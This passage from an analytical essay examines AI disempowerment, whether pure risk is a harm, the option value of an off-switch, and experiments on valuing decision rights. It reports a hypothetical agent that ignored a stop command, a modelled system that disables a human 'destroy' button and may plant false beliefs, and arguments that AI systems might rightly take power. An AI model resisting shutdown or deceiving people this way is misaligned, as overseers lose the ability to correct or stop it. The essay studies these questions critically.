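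*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse. Humanity reaches it by permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people survive and prosper. The paper describes a future by whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity they have, and how much agency they have, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It does not combine the three into one severity score. For example, billions of healthy people could have almost no agency, while the survivors of a disaster that killed most of humanity might still be able to rebuild and govern themselves.

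This affects how anyone should add up the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if one happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 80 per cent. The first part is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people permanently lose their influence without any disaster, the total is 5 per cent, and someone who looked only for disasters would miss more than half of it. (These numbers are invented, since the analysis gives no estimates.)

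But listing disempowerment as an endpoint doesn't show that it belongs on the list. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the classification involves moral judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and that an assessment which counted successors to humanity might have to classify even human extinction differently. Their definition excludes temporary delegation and any finite interruption of control, so case A falls well outside it. Case C counts as disempowerment if the system also controls civilisation's long-term direction. It is existential only if the people in it have lost most of their potential, and a defender of the consequence view can say that they have realised it.

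### Successors worth welcoming

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers doubted that disempowerment would necessarily be bad. Aschenbrenner thought that AI systems people had failed to correct would probably have values that were only subtly wrong, and that might be better than human values. Tarsney thought it plausible that, in some of the futures where AI systems take power, people had wrongly refused to give it to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view, doubting that humans are wise enough to be left in charge.

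The best argument that only the consequences count is that a future is presumably good if it contains beings who enjoy their lives, understand the world and treat one another well. None of this requires the beings in charge to be human, and humans have often ruled cruelly. AI systems might be conscious and happy, and they might share many human values because people built them. Carlsmith accepts that sophisticated AI systems might have just claims to political rights and autonomy. If so, humanity might do them a great injustice by keeping control for ever, and the best future might be one in which it had given up control.

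Carlsmith thinks some optimists are wrong to rely on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and do it. A program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even once it understands what people mean by a good move. Strategic, intelligent humans have also committed atrocities. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but thinks it unwise to depend on this when AI systems are much more powerful than people. The remaining hope is that the systems would happen to be conscious, happy or nearly aligned. This might be true, but people have little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

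The more persuasive reply grants that a future run partly by AI might be better. Carlsmith denies that humans have "some deep right to power over AI systems we build". He thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right, but that people should choose to do so knowingly and not lose control before they are mature enough to understand the choice. This is close to the option-value view that wrongly keeping power is easier to correct than wrongly losing it, because people can hand power over later but may never get it back.

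Tarsney worries that people might never hand over control. Waiting does have drawbacks, since AI systems might suffer in the meantime and the people in charge might become attached to their position. But these are reasons for humanity to reconsider its decision regularly, which it can do only while the decision is still its own. The argument for successors is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment must be a catastrophe, but it gives much less support to letting AI systems take power by accident.

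### A risk that comes to nothing

The consequence view also has trouble with events like case A, where people lose control for six hours, regain it and find nothing damaged. Many people feel that something bad happened during those hours. Defenders of the view can still explain this by claiming that losing control harms people immediately by exposing them to risk. That works only if being at risk is itself a harm, which philosophers have debated for more than twenty years, mostly using examples about guns.

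Philosophers call a risk pure when it neither leads to the injury it threatens nor becomes known to the person exposed to it. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives a typical example. A woman's housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she is asleep. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. Suppose that there was one bullet in six chambers, so that her chance of being shot was about 17 per cent, and that she lives to ninety without ever finding out. She never worries about the risk, and never has to buy a lock or move house because of it.

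Bowen thinks everyone should agree that what the housemate did matters morally. The question is whether she also harmed the sleeper. Those who say she did usually rely on Feinberg's interest account and look for an interest that the risk set back. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. The sleeper would have preferred not to have a gun pointed at her. On Finkelstein's account, the housemate lowered the sleeper's welfare by acting against that preference, even though no bullet was fired.

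Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that the concept of harm covers only core interests, such as life and health. People's interest in avoiding the risk of injury derives from their interest in avoiding injury, and in his view setting back a derived interest does not harm anyone. Bowen makes a similar point about desires with the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good. In the same way, the sleeper wanted there to be no gun because she didn't want to be shot. Nobody shot her, so by this reasoning the gun's presence did her no harm.

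Some people may hate being at risk for its own sake, and Bowen allows that a risk might then harm them. But it would be odd if the housemate harmed only sleepers with that unusual attitude. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the desire-based account against such objections but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks how a probability could interfere with anyone's interests. He imagines an attacker who means to load one live round but loads a blank by mistake. She reasonably believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing her target, but he is in no danger. The risk exists only in her belief, which cannot set back his interests.

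Other risks seem to be out in the world. Rowe imagines a gun that fires if a lottery machine with twenty balls draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 won't come up. A guardian who looked after the victim's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk was not itself a harm, because a harm would have given the guardian a reason to pay.

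Stefánsson replies that there was no risk to remove in this example. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defines an objective probability as the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of a shot is zero; otherwise, the risk is a fact about the world, like the temperature. Hot weather can make running unsafe for a woman, and an unnoticed heart condition can set back her interest in safety even if it never troubles her.

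This answers Rowe's example, but it means fewer risks could count as harms. Once the housemate's revolver has stopped spinning, the bullet is in a particular chamber. If anyone could have known which, then on Stefánsson's definition the chance of a shot was already zero, and the sleeper was in no danger when her housemate pulled the trigger. Many everyday risks might disappear in the same way, because they reflect what people happen not to know.

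### Options, dignity and unchecked power

Other philosophers have looked for an interest that does not derive from the interest in avoiding injury. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek finds it in autonomy, which he thinks requires an adequate range of acceptable options. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker who goes another way is unhurt but has one fewer safe route. Oberdiek thinks risks close off options in the same way. When a bullet passes just to the left of a man's head, he has lost the option of stepping safely in that direction.

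Oberdiek's account is the closest of these to the option-value view, since both count a lost choice as a loss whether or not anyone would have used it. But it fits the roulette case badly. The sleeper wasn't choosing anything, so Bowen asks which valuable option she lost. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, raises the same problem using the example of a gunman who shoots at someone in a coma. Bowen adds that babies do not yet have the autonomy Oberdiek describes, so on this account playing roulette with a baby would not harm it, though playing it with the mother might harm her.

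Placani thinks that some risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. Someone who tries to kill a woman treats her as a mere target, and she is worse off for it even if the attacker misses and she never finds out. Placani accuses Perry of assuming his conclusion, because he supposes that risks set back no core interest even though his own list of core interests includes dignity. She also argues that a victim who is then shot has not suffered two harms, one from the risk and one from the bullet, because the injury includes the risk that led to it.

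She deliberately limits her claim to people who impose a risk because they intend to do harm, and leaves open which reckless or negligent risks might also count. Rowe has a good answer even to this narrower claim. The attacker who loaded a blank insulted the victim just as badly as if the round had been live. If the insult is the harm, it would occur even without any real danger, so the danger isn't what causes it.

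*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with a real case. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets, and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son, and his mother complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the wrong lay in the relationship between the company and the residents. The company could decide how much danger the residents lived with, and they had little power to avoid or contest its decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination and consider it a moral harm, which people can suffer even if no car ever hits them.

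This account explains the mother's complaint better than the others do. But on this account too, the harm comes from something that accompanies the risk. If the residents had voted for the tests and could have stopped them at any time, the cars would have been just as likely to hit a child, but the company would not have dominated anyone. And making the cars safer would not have given the residents any say in the tests.

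The housemate in the roulette case clearly wronged the sleeper and may have insulted or briefly dominated her, but it is difficult to show that the 17 per cent chance also harmed her. *On the harm of imposing risk of harm* similarly concludes that risk is harmful only contingently and in a narrow range of cases. It might have harmed the sleeper if she had woken up terrified, for example. Stefánsson's account is the most promising alternative, but it depends on a disputed theory of probability.

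### Case A with and without harmful risks

Suppose the agent in case A had a working login to the company's payroll. Given what the operators knew at the time, there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would do $50 million of damage before they stopped it. The expected harm was $50,000, more than twice the cost of the investigation. In the end it did nothing, and the staff never heard about it.

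If risk is a harm, the staff suffered one during those six hours, and the shutdown did not undo it. Its size is unclear. The $50,000 is an estimate of possible damage, and nothing in the debate shows that it is also the price of having been exposed. Rowe points out that many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed, so the company might owe its employees something for an event that never affected them. (Courts have had to deal with claims of this kind.)

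The accounts would also find harm under different conditions. Finkelstein's would count the staff as harmed if they would have preferred not to be exposed. Placani's main argument would not apply, because nobody intended to hurt them. Maheshwari and Nyholm would ask whether the staff had any say in how the company used the agent. On Stefánsson's account, the answer might depend on what the investigators found. If the login had expired before the agent got loose, there was no objective risk of damage through the payroll, as with a gun loaded with a blank. Even if the login worked, software can be predictable enough that an observer with complete information might have known from the start that the agent would sit idle. In that case the objective risk would also have been zero, even if the operators were reasonably frightened.

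If risk is not a harm, the only harm in case A was the $20,000 the company paid for the investigation, though the company may still have wronged its staff by running the agent carelessly. After the shutdown, the operators may also have reason to expect more future harm than they did the day before, because an agent that ignored one stop command may ignore another, and copies of the same model may be running elsewhere. A defender of the consequence view can treat case A as serious for that reason, without claiming that it harmed anyone besides the company.

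Even if risk is a harm, losing control is only one source of risk. An obedient agent that its operators could stop at any moment might have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 million of damage before they noticed. It would then expose the staff to the same risk and, on most of these accounts, harm them in the same way. In case C, where the system is certain to remain benign, nobody is at risk, so the fallback implies no harm.

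For six hours, the operators in case A had certainly lost the ability to stop the agent, whatever it was likely to do. They turned out to need that ability only to end the episode, so whether losing it harmed them depends on how much an option is worth to someone who may never use it.

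## Models of the value of keeping options open

Economists have a method for valuing an option that its owner may never use. They developed it for parks and wild land, but it applies to any choice that people can't undo and whose outcome they don't yet know. They can therefore use it to estimate the value of an off-switch, even if nobody ever presses it.

### Paying for a park without visiting it

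Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, introduced the idea that people will sometimes pay to keep a service available even if they aren't using it. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell his example of a privately owned park with giant sequoias. Suppose the park costs $1 million a year to run, and the owner takes in only $900,000 even after charging each visitor the most they would pay. The owner will close it. But if 100,000 other people would each pay $2 a year to keep the chance of going, the park is worth $1.1 million a year and closing it is a mistake. The owner can't collect the $2 because only visitors pay. Weisbrod counted this value even for people who never visit.

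He thought this "option demand" mattered most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, can't store, and can't easily get back once production stops. Reiling and Anderson add that there must be no good substitute. An off-switch for an AI system meets most of these conditions. Operators seldom need it and can't predict when they will, and they may find it very hard to bring an escaped system back under control. Whether there is a good substitute varies, though. If the operators can also unplug the server, losing the stop command matters little to them.

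An early critic, Long, dismissed option value as "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", meaning that economists had already counted it among the benefits people expect to enjoy. Another economist, Lindsay, defended it as something like an insurance premium. Reiling and Anderson side with Lindsay when people are unsure whether they will want the thing. Someone certain never to want it would pay nothing for the option, but might still be glad the thing exists. Economists call this existence value and treat it separately. People who want humanity to keep an off-switch even if it will certainly never need one have something like existence value in mind, which calculations of option value don't include.

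### Deciding before the facts are in

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions that people can make now or postpone until they know more. Arrow and Fisher's example was a tract of wild land. People can build on it now or later, but once they build, they can't restore the wilderness. They will learn only later how much they value the wilderness.

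Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, works through a simple version in which the wilderness turns out to be worth either less or more than the buildings. If people expect to learn which, the immediate gain from building has to be larger to justify starting at once. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. The effect doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the decision-maker here cares only about the average result.

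Quasi-option value is the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting when people will learn something, minus the value of waiting when they won't. What happens during the wait is the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves:

Quasi-option value = E[max u(x, θ)] − max E[u(x, θ)]

Here x is the later choice, θ is whatever people don't yet know, u is how good the result is, and E is the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, people learn θ and then make the best choice for it, while in the second they have to pick whatever does best on average. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

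### What an off-switch is worth

Suppose a company is thinking of handing its operations over to an AI system for good. There is an 80 per cent chance that the system turns out well, which is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it turns out badly, which is worth −20. Switching it off is worth 0. An irrevocable handover is then worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the company keeps a working off-switch, and finds out which kind of system it has before any damage occurs, it can stop a bad one:

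0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

A company that waited but learned nothing would have to decide based on the average payoffs. It would hand over control and expect a payoff of 4. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 4 = 4. In this example, the company also loses 4 if the system escapes its control before the company has learned anything.

| Situation | Keeping the switch | Irrevocable handover | Cost of losing the switch |
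|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a bad system | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% chance of a bad system, and the switch works half the time | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| No chance of a bad system | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of a bad system | 5 | −5 | 10 |

An unreliable switch is worth less because half of the bad systems keep running. In the last row, where the odds are even, a company that learned nothing could still refuse the system and get 0, so the quasi-option value is only 5. Losing control lowers the expected payoff by 10, because the company loses the power to refuse a bad bet as well as the power to learn.

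An irreversible action can still be worth taking. If handing over at once brought an extra 5 that the company would miss by waiting, the handover would be worth 9 and the company should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), make the same point about land. They say that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

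In four cases out of five, the company in the first row loses its switch and nothing bad follows. It gets its 10, exactly as it would have with the switch. There is still a reasonable sense in which it suffered a loss of 4 that later disappeared. On the day it lost the switch, it would have paid up to 4 to get it back, but once it learns that the system is a good one, it would pay nothing. Similarly, if a thief steals a lottery ticket on the morning of the draw and the ticket doesn't win that evening, the thief still took something worth the price of a ticket, because the owner could have sold it at lunchtime. Anyone who judges harm only by how things turn out, however, will say that the company lost nothing.

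### Option value as a kind of consequence

The 4 in the first row is also the expected harm that the switch would have prevented, a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. Likewise, in the version of case A where the agent could reach the payroll, a working stop command would have been worth up to $50,000 to the company, which is the expected harm. Adding the command's value to the expected harm would count the same danger twice. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar point about land. They treat quasi-option value as a correction to analyses that don't properly allow for what people will learn, not as a separate benefit in those that do.

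Control lets people redirect an AI system to better uses as well as prevent damage. Suppose a system is certain to produce a value of 10 in its current use, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody discovers a use worth 30. A company that can redirect the system has an expected value of 12, so losing control lowers that value by 2 even though nothing bad can happen. This loss still depends on outcomes, because it would be zero if nobody could ever find a better use.

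Option value, as economists define it, supports a consequence view that looks ahead and counts missed benefits along with damage. It explains why losing control can be a loss on the day it happens, and why people should mind even if they expect to be lucky. It doesn't explain why anyone should object to case C, where the system is certain to stay benign. If the people in that case would never want to change anything about the system, their power to correct it had no option value. Anyone who thinks they still lost something must believe that having a choice is valuable apart from what people get by choosing.

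### Counting the choices

Economists usually value a set of options by its best member. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. On the usual method, Jill is as well off when engineering is the only job open to her as when she picks it from a long list. By the same method, removing the off-switch from a system that everyone wants to keep running makes no one worse off.

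One reason Jill's other options might matter, according to Foster, is that she may be undecided and end up preferring to teach. One list of jobs then gives her at least as much "effective freedom" as another if it does at least as well under every preference she might turn out to have. This resembles Weisbrod's option value and has the same limit, which is that the extra jobs matter only because she may come to want one of them.

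In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) give value to the number of options itself. They start from three conditions that sound harmless. If a person has only one option, her freedom of choice is the same whichever option it is. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. The only way to rank menus that meets all three conditions is to count their options. Any two menus with one option each are equal, and adding options to both, one at a time, keeps them equal, so all menus with the same number of options offer the same freedom. A menu with more options always offers more freedom.

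The intrinsic view needs this result for case C. A choice between running a system and stopping it ranks above having no choice, even if everyone is certain that nobody will ever stop it. But counting options also has absurd results. A control panel with 200 screen colours and no stop button would give its operator a hundred times as many options as a panel with only "run" and "stop". Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule naive, and Foster calls it profoundly arbitrary. The third condition is probably the one to give up, because adding a blue train to a menu that already has a red train gives a traveller less new choice than adding it to a menu that has only a boat.

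The obvious fix is to give more weight to options that matter more. But if an option matters because somebody might want what it leads to, its value still comes from outcomes. Defenders of the intrinsic view therefore need a reason to value having options that doesn't depend on what those options lead to.

The political philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes the specific value of freedom, such as the value of being free to practise a religion, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as freedom. Freedom could have non-specific value only as a means, as money does. But according to *The importance of liberty is not in its value*, Carter makes the bolder claim that freedom has value independently of the actions it allows and of any other consequence.

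*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects that claim. On its account, freedom lets actions have value without adding any value of its own. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint isn't being generous, because he isn't free to keep it. If he were free to keep it and gave it away, his generosity would have value, but his having been able to refuse would add none. This still leaves critics of case C an argument. People who could stop a system and decide every year to keep it are governing themselves, while people who are stuck with it are not, even if they like it just as much. Self-government requires the off-switch here, so if self-government is valuable, the switch matters whether or not it has any value of its own.

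Even if Carter is right, people who lose control of an AI system don't necessarily have less freedom overall. A system that runs a farm may free the farmer to do many things she never had time for, and she might gain far more options than she loses by being unable to switch it off. To know whether she has more freedom overall, someone would need to measure everything she can do.

### Measuring human power

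Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such a measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and design an AI system that would try to increase it. The system would need a model of how the world works, a list of goals people could conceivably have, and a model of how a person with each goal would behave. It wouldn't know or guess what anyone actually wants. The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham have yet to test it on a working system.

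The measure starts with one person and one goal, defined as a set of states of the world that she might want. It scores each goal by C, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced a little for every step of delay. The probability accounts for her own mistakes and for what other people and the AI system are likely to do. C is 1 for a goal she has already reached and 0 for one she has no chance of reaching.

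Her power, I, combines the scores for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all goals)

The result is in bits. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has three bits of power, because 2³ is 8. Squaring the scores rewards reliability. Two certain goals give one bit, while four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance give none. (The derivation allows any power greater than one, but Heitzig and Potham consider squaring the natural choice.)

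The next step combines the power of everyone alive into a single figure, P:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The number ξ sets how much extra weight the measure gives to people with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have two bits each, P is 1. If one has four bits and the other none, the total is the same, but P falls to about −0.1. Setting ξ to 3 protects people with little power very strongly. If one person then drops from one bit to none, no increase in the power of seven others who had one bit each can make up for it. Someone with unlimited power adds nothing to P.

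Finally, the measure has to cover the future, which is uncertain:

L = −log₂ E[(sum of γᵗ × 2^(−ηP) over future times t)^ρ]

2^(−ηP) is a penalty that grows steeply as people's combined power falls, so a short period of near-total powerlessness can outweigh a long period of slightly greater power. The discount γ makes later penalties count for less. E averages over possible futures, and a higher ρ gives the system more reason to avoid uncertainty. The system favours actions that lead to a higher L, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure almost certainly leaves out something important about power.

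This measure is still a form of counting, and it has some of the same trouble with trivial options. It treats all goals alike, so painting a door blue counts as much as staying alive. Staying alive gets extra weight indirectly, because most other goals require it. But the result depends on which goals the designers list, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate list could lead the system into wishful thinking.

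### How a system that protects human power would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what the system would do in some very simple situations. It wouldn't offer people endless menus, because people would make too many mistakes choosing from them. With squared scores, though, their formula implies that the menu should grow until a person picks what she wants only about half the time, which seems like far too long a menu.

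The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Under the paper's formula, obeying at once gives her a score of about 0.89 for getting what she wanted. Asking her to confirm once raises the score to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The system would eventually obey, because a person whose orders are never carried out can't reach her goals.

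The system's behaviour towards its own controls is more awkward. Heitzig and Potham give a person two buttons, one that pauses the system and one that destroys it, and let the system disable either. In most versions of the model, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. A pause only interrupts the system's help, whereas destruction would end it permanently and put many of the person's goals out of reach. If pauses were too likely, or too disruptive for someone who relied on the system, it would disable the pause button as well.

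So a system designed to protect human power would take away some human control. People could reach more goals, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by being in control, but they would be less able to shut the system down, which is what the EU's code of practice addresses. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the system is helpful. In the handover example, the switch was valuable only because the system might be bad. A system that assumes it will keep helping ignores that possibility. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even reducing human power. They propose this to make people less dependent on the system, but it would also give the system a reason to value people's ability to stop it.

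Heitzig and Potham expect other side effects too. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate, or move power from some people to others. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise human power as the measure defines it. That is a weak defence, since a measure that gives no weight to honesty is unlikely to settle a disagreement about whether to allow deception. They also suggest penalising the system for leaving people with mistaken beliefs about how others will act.

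### When giving up control keeps more options open

As with the destroy button, using one option can remove many others, so people who give up one option may keep more choices overall. Bank managers have long used safes with time locks, which nobody can open overnight. A manager with such a safe has less control until morning, but robbers gain nothing by threatening her, and the money is still available the next day.

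In the handover example, people who keep the switch never do anything terrible with the system. Suppose instead that there is some chance, q, that they will use it to start a war or make some other mistake worth −20 that they can't reverse, and that handing over control would prevent this. Keeping control is then worth:

(1 − q) × 8 + q × (−20) = 8 − 28q

An irrevocable handover is still worth 4, so it becomes the better choice once q is more than one in seven. Carlsmith's argument for waiting was that people can hand over power later but may never get it back. The argument holds only if people are still around and free to decide later. Waiting can also close off options that the system would have opened. Reiling and Anderson raise this point about development projects, asking whether what people build in place of a natural area might have its own option value.

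People can often prevent their own worst mistakes without permanently giving up control. They can let a system refuse certain orders, much as a time lock keeps a safe shut at night, and still have the power to change the rules later. A permanent handover makes sense only if people would misuse that power too, and if they have good reason to trust the system more than themselves.

People may have to give up some control of an AI system to find out whether they can trust it. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. An oil company has to drill a few wells to find out how much oil lies off the coast of California. Similarly, a company may learn how an AI agent handles a budget only by giving it one. How much control to give up then depends on how much is needed to learn something, and a small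 budget may be enough.

But the company can learn about the oil from a few test wells because testing doesn't change the oil. An AI system might behave well only while people could switch it off. They would then learn how it behaves without that constraint only after permanently giving up the ability to switch it off, when the knowledge could no longer help them decide.

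## Experiments and surveys on whether people value control for its own sake

The people in case C will never need an off-switch, so if they still want one, it must be for some reason other than what it would do for them. Economists have looked for this kind of preference by testing whether people will give up money to decide something themselves. They use "intrinsic value" to mean whatever deciding is worth to someone beyond the payoffs. This is a little broader than final value, because it includes any pleasure people get from being in charge.

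### Separating the decision from the result

People who insist on deciding usually think they will decide better, which makes the intrinsic value of deciding hard to measure. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) addressed this problem with an experiment that pairs two strangers, a principal and an agent. One of them chooses between two risky projects. Both earn more if the chosen project succeeds, but usually each would earn more from a different project. Whoever decides also chooses how much effort to make, and alone pays for it. An effort of 50 gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

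The principal starts with the right to decide. She states which project and how much effort she would choose, and names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide instead. The agent chooses his effort without seeing this minimum, and he gets to decide only if his effort reaches it. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy keeping the decision or handing it over. With a lower minimum, she may have to hand over on terms she dislikes, and with a higher one, she may miss terms she would have liked.

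The experimenters then turn her answers into two lotteries, without telling her. One has the same odds and payoffs as keeping control, and the other has the same odds and payoffs as handing control to an agent who makes exactly the minimum effort she required. Both lotteries pay another participant what the agent would have earned, in case she cares about the agent's earnings. She names the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each lottery.

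Nobody decides anything in the lotteries. The participant has already treated keeping control and handing it over as equally good, so if she cares only about payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. If the lottery based on handing over is worth more to her, the difference is the compensation she wanted for giving up control.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give the example of a principal who can keep control or delegate to an agent. Keeping control gives her a 50 per cent chance of 195 points and a 50 per cent chance of 75. She will delegate only if the agent's effort is at least 40, which would give her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. If she values the first lottery at 140 points and the second at 160, making the decision herself is worth 20 points to her.

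The large majority of Bartling and colleagues' participants, who were Swiss, placed a positive value on deciding, and the average value was 27 points. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals, all students. The average value they placed on deciding was between 19 and 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the experiment, or 13 to 25 per cent of what the lotteries were worth. In France this came to about one euro. Across both countries, 89 per cent of the principals placed a positive value on deciding.

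Two of the ten games are particularly relevant to case C, because both projects paid both players the same and the players could disagree only about effort. French participants still wanted a premium for handing over the decision. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) report in *Decision Rights* that Bartling and colleagues found people valued deciding more when their interests were closer to the agent's. So people don't seem to want control only as protection against someone with different aims.

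The method is hard for participants. A principal might name a high minimum as if she were bargaining, although this is pointless because the agent can't see her demand. She would then appear to value control when she had only misunderstood the game. Ferreira and colleagues still found the premium after allowing for differences in reasoning ability, dislike of losses and people's tendency to imagine that they control chance events. But they accept that the experiment is abstract and demanding.

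### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler test. Participants first estimated the chance that they would answer a quiz question correctly, and the chance that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They then chose which of the two to bet on, and won $20 if that person answered correctly. Someone who gave herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 65 per cent, but bet on herself, gave up $1 on average (5 per cent of $20).

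The participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the choices, whereas people who wanted only the money would have done so in 56.4 per cent. On average, the participants were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets.

In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) gave more detail about 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. They reported a smaller gap among the 86 who estimated their chances. These participants bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices, while their own estimates justified doing so in 56.3 per cent. Accurate estimates would have justified 50 per cent. Overconfidence therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the excess over 50 per cent, and the wish for control for about a third.

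The participants would give up only a limited amount of money to keep control. When their two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 12 percentage points more often than they would have if they cared only about money. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. On the stricter of two methods, 18 of the 69 participants with consistent choices paid to keep control, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither.

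This experiment may not be about control in the sense that matters for AI. The partner had no power over anyone and didn't know who had bet on him. A participant might bet on herself for the same reason football fans bet on their own team. If so, she wanted to win by her own efforts, and losing the ability to shut down a company's AI agent wouldn't frustrate that wish.

### Why people want to decide

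Ferreira and colleagues tested what people were paying for. In one version of their experiment, another person, the agent, took over when the principal gave up control. In another, a simple computer program took over and nobody else was involved. In a third, the program decided on behalf of a person who had no say but received the agent's earnings. The principals knew that the program always chose the project that favoured the agent's side and picked its effort at random.

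| Who decides if the principal gives up control | Average premium in France (points) | Average premium in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | 37 | 41 |
| A program acting for another person | 42 | 31 |

The premium people paid to keep control was not much lower when a program would take over instead of a person, and in Japan it was about twice as high. This suggests that they did not mainly dislike being subject to someone else's decisions. They also did not pay significantly more when keeping control gave them power over someone else's earnings. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people wanted "self-reliance", meaning carrying out their own decisions. That fits the argument from self-determination better than Pettit's argument about domination, because people wanted to decide even when no one could have dominated them.

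Neri and Rommeswinkel reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, one player bid for the right to set both players' payoffs by picking a card from his own box. If his bid failed, the other player set them by picking a card from a different box. In one version the bidder's box held a single card, so winning gave him no choice and only stopped the other player from setting his payoff. Bidders offered more than their attitudes to risk could explain. The excess was about 20 per cent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, and it was about as large when winning gave them no choice as when it gave them one.

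Neri and Rommeswinkel infer that most people value deciding because they dislike other people interfering in their outcomes. This dislike best explained the bids for the right to decide of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the analysis. But only 22 of the bidders faced the version with a single card, where winning brought freedom from interference but no choice. In the other versions winning brought both, so nobody could tell the two motives apart.

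Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not give up money to reduce others' interference in their pay when the interference did not affect their expected earnings. The minority who did so gave up a meaningful part of their earnings. An average premium can therefore come from a few people who care a great deal, even if most don't care at all.

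Why people value control affects whether they would object to losing it to a faulty control program. Neri and Rommeswinkel count something as interference only if another party's preferences determine what happens to a person. A faulty control program has no preferences, so people who dislike interference would have no special objection to it, just as Pettit's account implies that a river can't dominate a farmer. People who want to carry out their own decisions would object to both interference and the faulty program.

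### Handing decisions to machines

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reports a 2016 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the result. The paper suggests that people want what happens to them to be their own doing, and that even a slight adjustment makes the prediction partly theirs.

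In Normann, Rulié and colleagues' *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a market game could leave their prices to a self-learning algorithm. Between 45 and 86 per cent delegated, and significantly more did so when they could override the algorithm's decisions. But an override is useful to anyone who thinks the algorithm might make a mistake, so its popularity doesn't show that people want control for its own sake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's result doesn't show this either if participants believed that their adjustments would improve the predictions.

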